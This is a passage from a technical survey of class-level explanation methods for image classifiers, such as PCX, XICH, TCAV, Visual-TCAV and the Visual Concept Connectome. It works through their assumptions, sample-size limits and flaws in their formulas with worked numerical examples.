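The coverage test is easier than the task PCX is meant for, because different species usually differ more than two strategies within one class do. Nobody has a list of a network's true strategies to compare with the clusters. The user also chooses the number of prototypes. If the user asks for eight, PCX returns eight, even if the class has only one strategy that varies smoothly. Adding prototypes raised coverage but made the prototypes less stable when the researchers recalculated them from different parts of the data. Dreyer and colleagues leave the automatic choice of this number to future work.

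They also warn that the covariance estimates become unstable when there are few images. This is because each covariance matrix for a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 training images to divide among all its clouds. K-means, a simpler clustering method, needs no covariances, and its coverage was only slightly lower on VGG-16 (55.7%) and 4.4 percentage points lower on EfficientNet-B0.

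A match with a prototype doesn't mean that the network has a good reason for its prediction. Dreyer and colleagues used PCX to detect images unlike anything in the training data. It beat three established methods on networks trained to recognise birds, but one of those methods was slightly better on average on networks trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In one failure, VGG-16 classified a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset as a "Windsor tie". PCX rated the picture as typical of the class because many training photographs of ties were also blurry, and the network had learned to use blur as evidence for a tie. Investigators therefore need to examine the common prototypes as well as the outliers.

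### Which images of a class dominate

Grad-CAM can also compare groups of images within a class. Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025), in *Unpacking “Baby”*, introduced XAI-based Intra-Class Hierarchies (XICH) to find out which kinds of image produce the strongest Grad-CAM evidence. XICH averages the activations of each channel in the last convolutional layer and uses these averages to cluster the images of a class. It then puts four images from two clusters into a 2 × 2 mosaic and computes a Grad-CAM map of the mosaic for their shared class. If $R(x)$ is the sum of the map over the quadrant that contains image $x$, the dominance of cluster $i$ over cluster $j$ in mosaic $m$ is

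$$d_{ij}(m) = \frac{\sum_{x \in i} R(x)}{\sum_{x \in m} R(x)}.$$

XICH averages this value over 25 mosaics for each pair of clusters. If each cluster supplies two of the four images, a dominance of 0.5 means that neither cluster dominates.

Santos and colleagues used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For "baby", front views of faces dominated side views, which dominated babies further away in bed. For "train", colourful trains seen from the side dominated darker ones seen from the front. The clusters with the lowest dominance generally had few counterparts in the training data, so low dominance may indicate that a kind of image was rare in training. There were exceptions, such as aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, where the clusters were very similar and one had only three images.

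Dominance was not correlated with the class score or the probability of the individual images, so it measures something that these do not. It is harder to say what, because a mosaic shrinks four photographs and puts them side by side, and the network might respond differently to each one alone. Five clusters give ten pairs per class, or 1,000 pairs across CIFAR-100. If no cluster truly dominated another, a test at the usual 5% level would still produce about 50 significant differences.

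XICH also clusters activations, whereas SpRAy and PCX cluster relevance. Its groups therefore contain images that produce similar activations, even if the network uses different evidence to classify them. The result for "baby" shows that front views produce more evidence than side views, but not whether that evidence comes from the eyes, the skin or the blanket.

### From a channel to the classes that use it

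An investigator who has found a suspicious channel can then look for the classes that use it. After finding a watermark in a photograph of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues used Relevance Maximization to find the classes in which one of the watermark channels, VGG-16's channel 361, contributed most.

Similar watermarks appeared in photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, and CRP maps confirmed that the channel's relevance came from the lettering. Explaining one photograph had thus led to a clue that the network used for at least six classes. But a list of the classes with the highest relevance does not show what fraction of the safe or mop photographs have a watermark, or how many of them the network would still recognise without it.

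Achtibat and colleagues partly addressed the last question by removing the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, from the network's analysis of the safe. The network's confidence in "safe" changed, but the channels were not decisive for the correct classification, so the network must also have used other evidence. This agrees with Anders and colleagues' observation that accidental clues of this kind almost always appear alongside genuine features of the class, and so influence the network less than a deliberately planted trigger would.

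Achtibat and colleagues took the result as a sign that the network can recognise safes without a watermark, but one photograph is too little evidence for that. Other watermarked safes might be harder to recognise, and the researchers report another case in which the network depended strongly on a misleading clue.

### How many images are enough

Averages, counts and clusters can only include strategies that occur in the sample. If a strategy accounts for a share $p$ of a class, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen images all miss it is

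$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If a model uses a strategy on 2% of the images in a class, a random sample of 50 images has about a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of including no example of it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 images.

| Share of the class | Probability that 50 images miss it | Images needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

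A study that uses only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class could easily miss a strategy that affects one image in 50. If an investigator finds no sign of a strategy in 50 random images, the strategy could still affect nearly 6% of the class's images, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These numbers are minimums, because they assume that one example is enough to recognise a strategy. In a sample of 149 images, a strategy with a 2% share appears three times on average, which is too few to form a reliable cluster. A 95% chance of at least five examples requires 456 images. If the investigator or the algorithm notices only half of the examples, the effective share falls to 1%, and a 95% chance of noticing even one requires 299 images instead of 149.

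The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample of those the network will be used on. An investigator who explains only the most confident predictions may miss the rarer strategies. A larger sample from the same dataset doesn't help if the dataset is unrepresentative. For example, if every photograph of a safe came from websites that add watermarks, explaining more of them wouldn't show how the network recognises a safe without a watermark. Delzer and Bender had a related problem when they tried to correct networks, because their validation sets contained too few images without the misleading clue for them to choose reliably between versions of a network.

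### Biased attributions and ablation across a class

Averaging an attribution method's results over more images reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a method overstates a channel's contribution by 1 on average, and its errors vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the mean is 0.2 with 100 images and 0.02 with 10,000, but the estimate remains about 1 too high in both cases.

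These methods do have such biases. For example, gAP and the basic LRP rule can assign zero to two channels that duplicate each other's evidence. If this happens in every image of a class, the mean is also zero, counts omit both channels, and clustering cannot find the strategy that relies on them. If the $z^+$ rule gives nearly the same map for every class, clustering thousands of those maps may sort the scenes correctly but will reveal little about which evidence favoured the class.

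Ablation across the class provides a check that does not depend on the attribution method. The investigator removes a channel, runs the network on every image in the sample, and records both the fall in the class score and whether the prediction changes. In the example with classes X and Y, suppose that the strongest rival class always has a score of 0.5:

| Class | Removed | Class scores afterwards | Average fall | Predictions that change |
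|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 0 in half the images, 2 in the rest | 1 | Half |
| Y | A | 1 in every image | 1 | None |
| X | A and B | 0 in every image | 2 | All |
| Y | A and B | 0 in every image | 2 | All |

The average fall is the same for both classes, so it hides the two strategies just as the average contribution did, but the individual results distinguish them. The number of changed predictions also depends on the rival class's score. If that score were 1.5 instead of 0.5, removing A would change every prediction in class Y.

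Removing channels together can also reveal evidence that more than one of them carries. Testing every pair in a layer of 512 channels would take 130,816 runs per image, and larger groups would take many more. Attributions can narrow the search, for instance to channels that are prominent in the same PCX prototype. But attributions alone would again miss channels that carry the same evidence and all received a score of zero, so the search should also include channels that are often active in the same images.

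Ablation also has a bias, because setting a channel to zero may put the network in a state that no real image produces. Replacing the activation with the channel's average, as in the tests of gAP, is a milder change. Trying both would show whether the conclusion depends on the replacement value.

A class-wide test of the watermark would remove the relevant channels for many images of safes, some with a watermark and some without. If only the watermarked images lost much of their score, the channels would matter mainly for reading the watermark. If both groups did, the channels would also carry evidence about the safes themselves. The network also uses channel 361 for spiderwebs and pumas, so repeating the test on those classes would show how much permanently removing the channels would harm the network's ability to recognize them.

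## Finding the concepts of a class directly

An investigator can look for concepts shared by a set of images of a class, instead of explaining each image separately and combining the results. Here a concept is a direction in a layer rather than a single channel. Kowal and colleagues took this approach in the Visual Concept Connectome, which they developed partly in response to the limits of gAP and CRP. It builds on an older method for testing concepts that a person has chosen.

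### Testing a chosen concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures whether a class score responds to a concept such as stripes:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart.
3. Take the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector, $v_C$.
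4. For each image $x$ of the class, compute the gradient of the class score $h_k$ with respect to the layer's activations $f(x)$, and take its component along the concept vector:

$$S_C^k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

5. Report the share of the class's images for which this value is positive.

A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. If the value is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score of stripes for "zebra" is 0.8. To rule out chance results, the investigator repeats the procedure with different random images and runs a significance test. When Schrouff and colleagues tested "zebra", stripes scored high, while dots scored 0.18 and zigzags almost 0, which suggests that dots and zigzags count against the class.

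TCAV takes the gradient for one image at a time, just as Grad-CAM and gAP do. Unlike them, it uses the same direction for every image and has a stated rule for combining the results across images. But the rule only counts the signs of those results and ignores their sizes.

### What a count of signs leaves out

A TCAV score does not measure how often a network relies on a concept. If only average pooling and one layer of class weights follow the last convolutional layer, the gradient at that layer is the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In the earlier example of collars and fur, both would get a TCAV score of 1, although fur adds far more to the average "cat" score.

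Opposite effects can also cancel in the TCAV score. In the earlier brightness network, which computes $|a - b|$, the concept "bright on the left" raises the score of images lit from the left and lowers the score of the others. If the class contains equal numbers of each, the TCAV score is 0.5. A test that treats 0.5 as "no effect" would discard the concept, even though it matters in every image.

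The opposite error occurs when a concept has a tiny effect with a consistent sign. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to recognise whether a red or green bar was horizontal or vertical. Colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still found that colour had a significant effect in two of the three layers. The activations encoded colour, so the linear classifier could find a direction for it, and TCAV counts the sign of the gradient along that direction even when the gradient is very small.

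Their alternative, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), combines TCAV with Integrated Gradients. It adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the image's activations, and multiplies the result by how far the activations moved in the concept's direction. If the baseline is the same set of activations with some of the concept subtracted, the result is the output with the concept minus the output without it. ICS then resembles ablation, but removes a direction instead of a channel. Averaging the values over a class takes their sizes into account, and ICS gave colour a score close to zero in the experiment with bars.

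For "basketball", the TCAV scores were 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, but they were also high for the directions representing the players' race (0.91) and gender (0.85). ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender could not be distinguished from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this result doesn't prove the network is unbiased. Averaging sizes would also not solve the brightness example, because the opposite effects would still cancel.

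They also asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". People without explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only the class-level scores and 82% for those who also saw scores for each picture. The task was about individual pictures, many of them unusual, so it was not a fair test of class-level explanations. But the results suggest that knowing what a network generally relies on helps little in predicting how it will label a particular image.

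De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, raise the same objection to counting signs. They point out that grass and dimples could have the same TCAV score for "golf ball" even if one contributed far more. Their method gives each image a map of where the concept occurs and a number for its contribution:

1. Subtract the average activations of random images from those of the concept images, and average over positions to get one weight per channel.
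2. Use these weights to combine the image's channels into a map of the concept.
3. Divide the class score among the layer's activations with Integrated Gradients, and keep only the positive shares.
4. Multiply the shares by the positive channel weights and by the map, and add up the results.

Averaging the numbers over, say, 200 images gives a score for the class. In a controlled experiment with a known answer, these scores were closer to that answer than TCAV's were.

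Keeping only positive values can produce misleading attributions, as the earlier example with concepts A (activations of 3 and 1) and B (1 and 3) shows. Suppose an image contains only A, random images leave both channels at zero, and this class has the highest score. Visual-TCAV then gives A an attribution of 1 and B an attribution of 0.2, although B is absent and would lower the score. De Santis and colleagues warn that the attributions of different concepts do not add up to the prediction, since concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

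### Getting the concepts from the images

TCAV and Visual-TCAV can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), from 2019, finds candidate concepts in the class images. It cuts each image into segments of similar colour, runs each segment through the network separately, and clusters the activations from one layer. Each cluster is a concept, and TCAV scores its importance.

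CRAFT, from 2023, replaces the clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique that Kondapaneni and colleagues used to merge CRP maps. This allows a piece of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts, whereas clustering assigns it only one. CRAFT scores each concept with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in an output is due to each input. It can also search an earlier layer for the parts of a concept, but Kowal and colleagues note that it does not measure how much each part contributes to the concept.

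In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) object that both methods assume a layer's activations are simple sums of concepts. They instead use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. They compared the methods by measuring how closely the reconstructed activations reproduced the network's predictions. For four animal classes on ResNet-50, TraNCE scored between 98.9% and 99.1% and CRAFT between 98.7% and 99.3%. Dropping the assumption therefore gained almost nothing on this measure, which doesn't test whether the concepts are meaningful to people.

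TraNCE also shows that the number of concepts can be arbitrary. Akpudo and colleagues set it to 32 for each class, but across nine classes and six networks, only 15 to 24 were clearly distinct. The rest were duplicates or hard to interpret.

### Building a Visual Concept Connectome

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) finds concepts in several layers and connects them in a graph that ends at the class. In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", for example, concepts for wheels and for asphalt feed into a concept in a later layer for a wheel on the road. Kowal and colleagues build each graph in three stages from 50 images of the class.

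The first stage cuts the images into segments. ACE does this by colour, but the VCC uses the activations of the layer it is analysing, so that the segments reflect distinctions the network makes. The VCC starts at the highest chosen layer and clusters neighbouring positions with similar activations. It then splits each segment further using the activations of the next layer down. The silhouette method sets the number of segments automatically.

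The second stage groups the segments into concepts. It blacks out everything outside a segment, runs the resulting image through the network up to the layer the segment came from, and averages each channel over its positions. K-means then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, and the procedure discards the small ones. The mean of each remaining cluster, called its centroid, represents a concept.

The third stage connects the concepts. For a concept in an earlier layer $j$, the procedure trains a concept activation vector $V_j$, using the concept's segments and random images from Broden. For a concept in a later layer $l$ with centroid $q_l$, it takes each segment $x$ of that concept and measures how its distance from the centroid responds to the earlier concept:

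$$S(x) = \nabla \big\lVert f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l \big\rVert \cdot V_j.$$

Here $f_j(x)$ stands for the activations in layer $j$, and $f_l$ computes layer $l$ from them. The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S(x)$ is positive. Kowal and colleagues compute each weight with 20 sets of random images and keep the connection only if the results differ significantly from 0.5. Connections from the last layer to the class use the ordinary TCAV score.

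### What the edge weights measure

The sign of this formula contradicts its explanation. Kowal and colleagues write that $S(x)$ should be positive when the earlier concept moves a segment closer to the later one. But a positive gradient of a distance means the distance grows. Suppose a later concept has a centroid of 5 in a single channel and a segment has an activation of 3. If the earlier concept raises the activation to 3.1, the distance falls from 2 to 1.9, so $S(x)$ is −1, although by their explanation it should be positive.

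The conference version has the same formula. The pseudocode in the supplement also has this sign, but it counts values above 1 instead of above 0 as in the paper. A minus sign in front of the gradient would make the formula match the text. If the experiments used the formula as printed, a weight of 0.9 between two layers would mean that the earlier concept moved 90% of the segments away from the later one.

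Correcting the sign leaves a second problem. Suppose the later concept has two segments with activations of 3 and 7, so their centroid is 5. An earlier concept that raises both activations moves the first segment closer to the centroid and the second further from it. The edge weight is then 0.5, which counts as no effect in the significance test, even though the earlier concept strengthened the later one in both segments.

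This cancellation is not specific to the numbers chosen. A k-means centroid $q$ is the mean of its segments' activations $z_i$, so the differences from it add up to zero. If an earlier concept changes the later layer by the same vector $u$ in every segment, then

$$\sum_i (z_i - q) \cdot u = 0,$$

however strong the effect is. Each term is the sensitivity $S$ of one segment multiplied by that segment's distance from the centroid, so the positive and negative sensitivities balance. An edge weight can still differ from 0.5 if the segments lie unevenly around the centroid or if the earlier concept affects them differently. But it is a poor measure of how strongly one concept supports another.

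The average weights for ResNet-50 fit this explanation:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Average segment size | Concepts per class | Average edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.2% of the image | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| Second | 11.9% | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| Third | 23.9% | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| Fourth | 47.9% | 3.0 | 0.92 |

Kowal and colleagues interpret the higher weights at the end as stronger connections. But the jump from 0.48 to 0.92 may come from a change of formula, because the last weight is an ordinary TCAV score, which does not involve a centroid. They also treat low weights as weak connections, but the least consistent effect is at 0.5. A weight of 0.1 would mean that the earlier concept had the opposite effect in 90% of the segments.

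### How well the concepts hold up

Kowal and colleagues tested each stage of the method on convolutional networks and vision transformers. For the first stage, they compared the size of the segments in each layer with the area of the image that a unit in that layer can respond to. Both grew towards the output, while ACE's segments stayed at about 2% of the image. This is weak evidence, because the VCC makes each layer's segments by splitting those of the layer above, so they have to shrink towards the input.

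The concepts were tested by subtracting a multiple of a concept's centroid from the activations at four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes, and comparing the effect with subtracting a random direction. In every network, accuracy fell faster when concepts were subtracted. For MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 with concepts and 0.32 with random directions, where a lower area means more damage.

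Random directions are a weak baseline, though. In a layer with thousands of channels, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the network uses. A centroid is an average of real activations, so subtracting it would probably disrupt the network more than subtracting a random direction, even if the clusters were meaningless. Comparing the concepts with averages of randomly chosen segments would be a better test.

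For the connections, they calculated each concept's path strength, the average edge weight over all its paths to the class. They also gave the network each of the concept's segments on its own and summed the class scores. Path strength correlated positively with this sum in both convolutional networks and transformers. The sum makes the correlation harder to interpret, because a concept with more segments gets a higher total even if each segment has the same score. Averaging over the segments would avoid this.

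Averaging the weights along a path can also be misleading. A path with weights of 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5, even though the second connection works against the class. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence for the graphs as a whole than for any single edge.

The last layer of the networks has only about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. Earlier layers have more, peaking at about 20 at 30–40% of the network's depth. In ResNet-50's graph for "tow truck", over half the concepts in the last two layers analysed were about the background, while MViT, a transformer, had only one background concept in those layers. Separate concepts can also reveal variety within a class. For "jay", an older network called GoogLeNet had one concept for blue jays and another for other jays in a late layer.

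Part of the fall in the number of concepts may come from the settings. The procedure discards clusters with fewer images than

$$Y = -102 + \frac{217}{1 + e^{-0.0004\,t}}.$$

If $t$ is the number of segments in the layer, as the explanation of the rule suggests, the minimum is much harder to reach in the last layer. The segments in ResNet-50's fourth stage cover about half the image each, so 50 images give about 100 segments. The 25 clusters then contain four segments on average, but a cluster needs segments from at least nine images to be kept. In the first stage, the 50 images give about 1,200 segments, so the clusters contain 48 on average, and the minimum is 32 images. These settings would therefore tend to produce few concepts in the last layer for any network.

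The silhouette method also needs at least two clusters, so each image splits into at least two parts, even if the network does not use the division between object and background.

### A tricycle classified as a rickshaw

Kowal and colleagues used the graphs to examine a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had labelled "rickshaw". They built one graph for each class, cut the photograph into segments, and found the concept closest to each segment. The wheel and handlebar matched concepts for "tricycle". But most segments were closer to concepts for "rickshaw", including the background and the tricycle's folding hood, which matched "rickshaw" from the second stage onwards. The photograph also lacked some things that usually appear with tricycles, such as children.

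This gives a more specific hypothesis than a heat map of the whole tricycle would, because it suggests that the hood caused the error and shows the layer where the confusion began. However, the match uses the distance between activations, not their contribution to the class score, so a segment can resemble a rickshaw concept without raising the "rickshaw" score. Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood and background may have caused the error. Covering the hood and classifying the photograph again would test this, as covering the dog's ear did in the gAP study.

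### Surroundings, mixed segments and small samples

Blacking out a segment's surroundings prevents them from influencing its concept, but it can also change how the segment affects the score. In the network that computes $|a - b|$, suppose an image has a brightness of 3 on the left and 1 on the right. More light on the right would lower the score. If we black out the left half, the score becomes $|0 - 1| = 1$, and more light on the right raises it. The blacked-out image therefore gives the wrong sign for the right half's effect in the original. The same problem can affect the VCC's connections, because the procedure calculates their gradients on isolated segments.

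K-means also gives each segment only one concept. In the example with A and B, a segment that contains both has activations of 4 and 4, which is equally far from A's centroid at (3, 1) and B's at (1, 3). The algorithm must assign the segment to one of them or create a third cluster for the combination.

The VCC handles channels that respond to several concepts and concepts that involve several channels, the cases behind half of Kowal and colleagues' objection to gAP and CRP. It does less to address superposition in the strict sense, because it looks for at most 25 concepts in a layer that may have 2,048 channels.

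Rare strategies are hard to find with only 50 images, and the minimum cluster size makes them even harder to find. By the calculation above, a concept in ResNet-50's last stage has to appear in at least nine of the 50 images, or 18%. If 10% of a class's images use a strategy and each supplies a single segment, the strategy has only about a 6% chance of appearing in at least nine images of a random sample. The sample would almost certainly include some examples, but the procedure would usually discard them or merge them with something else.

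Small samples also make the concept vectors unreliable. In the experiment with bars, Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of concept images from 30 for each dimension of the layer to one for every ten dimensions. A measure of how well ICS separated relevant from irrelevant concepts fell from 45% to 15%. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so even if each channel counted as a single dimension, all 100 or so segments would provide only about one for every 20 dimensions.

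The graph also omits how often concepts occur and which occur together. In the earlier example, class X relied on channel A in some images and channel B in others, while class Y relied on both in the same image. If A and B are concepts, both classes get the same graph, with each concept connected to the class. This information is easy to recover because every segment comes from a known image. Reporting how many of the 50 images contain each concept and each pair of concepts would make the VCC much closer to a class-wide explanation.

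### Concepts shared by all classes

A separate set of concepts for each class makes classes hard to compare, because the concept for grass in one graph may differ from the concept for grass in another. It also makes a complete analysis slow. On one graphics card, a VCC takes about 15 minutes for four layers and about 36 hours for every layer. All 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than ten days for four layers and about four years for every layer.

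Kim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose the Model*, instead learn one set of concepts per layer from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They take the activations at one position in each image, favouring positions that contributed more to the output so that backgrounds do not dominate. They cluster these activations into eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. To describe a new image, they write the activations at each position as a sum of a few concepts. Unlike the VCC, this method can represent several concepts at one position and more concepts than the layer has channels.

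Their Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) then measures the connections between layers. If $u_q$ is the strength of concept $q$ at one position in the earlier layer, its contribution to a later concept with direction $v_t$ is

$$u_q \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \sum_i w_i(\alpha) \cdot v_t}{\partial u_q}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $w_i(\alpha)$ is the later layer's activation at position $i$ when the earlier layer's activations are scaled by $\alpha$, from zero to their full values. The result has a size as well as a sign. It also measures movement along the later concept's direction instead of distance from a centroid, so a uniform effect does not cancel out.

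In ResNet-50, the method found concepts that several classes share, such as one for a bird's chest that the network used for both house finches and juncos. Another concept, for round heads, had a picture of a girl as its best example but also contributed to "junco". A method that used only junco photographs would probably have labelled this concept "bird's head".

Kim and colleagues tested the connections by removing earlier concepts in order of their contribution and measuring how much the later concept weakened. It weakened much faster than when they removed concepts at random. They used only 20 images and did not compare GIG with any other attribution method, so the test shows that GIG ranks connections better than chance, but not that it beats simpler methods.

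The number of examples per concept is also small. A layer with 2,048 channels gets 16,384 concepts from 50,000 activations, or about three activations per concept on average. The concepts come from the whole dataset, but GIG calculates each contribution from one image's activations.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) connects individual neurons, rather than directions, into a small circuit for each concept relevant to a given query. It adds neurons step by step, checking whether one depends on another and whether they have similar meanings. Because it finds several circuits per query, it can separate concepts that a single graph would mix. But it works from one query at a time, so it has the same problem of combining results as gAP and CRP.

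### Rebuilding a class and comparing two classes

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, test their concepts by using them to make the network predict the class. They take about 500 images that the network assigns to a class, including any it misclassifies, because leaving those out could hide why the network makes errors. At the last convolutional layer, they keep only the positions that supported the class, weighted by how much they supported it. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds four concepts. To illustrate each concept, they search 11.5 million small crops of ImageNet photographs for the closest matches.

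They then stack one crop for each concept into a single picture and classify it. They exclude crops that the network already assigns to the class, so that no crop can produce the prediction on its own. ResNet-50 still assigned the stacked picture to the intended class for 911 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For "basketball", the network classified two of the four crops as volleyballs, one as a jack-o'-lantern and one as a horizontal bar, but it classified the stacked picture as "basketball" with 96% confidence.

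Two of these crops, one showing a numbered jersey and the other feet on the floor of a sports hall, were enough for the network to predict "basketball" with 87% confidence. This is direct evidence that the network can predict the class without a basketball in the image. It also tests a combination of concepts, which a list of TCAV scores doesn't do. It doesn't show how often the network relies on that combination in ordinary photographs, and the network could also predict "basketball" in other ways that the four concepts miss.

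The test also identifies explanations that fail. For "Alaskan malamute", the four concepts produced a picture that the network classified as the very similar "Siberian husky", with 42% confidence against 26% for "malamute". The concepts were meant to explain the malamute class alone, and they mostly captured features that the two breeds share.

To find the differences, Herdt and Otero Baguer train a linear classifier to separate the activations that supported one class from those that supported the other. They use this classifier, instead of the attribution, to choose and weight the activations before extracting the concepts. The new malamute concepts produced a picture that the network classified as "malamute" with 81% confidence. Because the classifier is trained on two classes, the malamute explanation depends on the class it is compared with, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes form almost half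 a million pairs.
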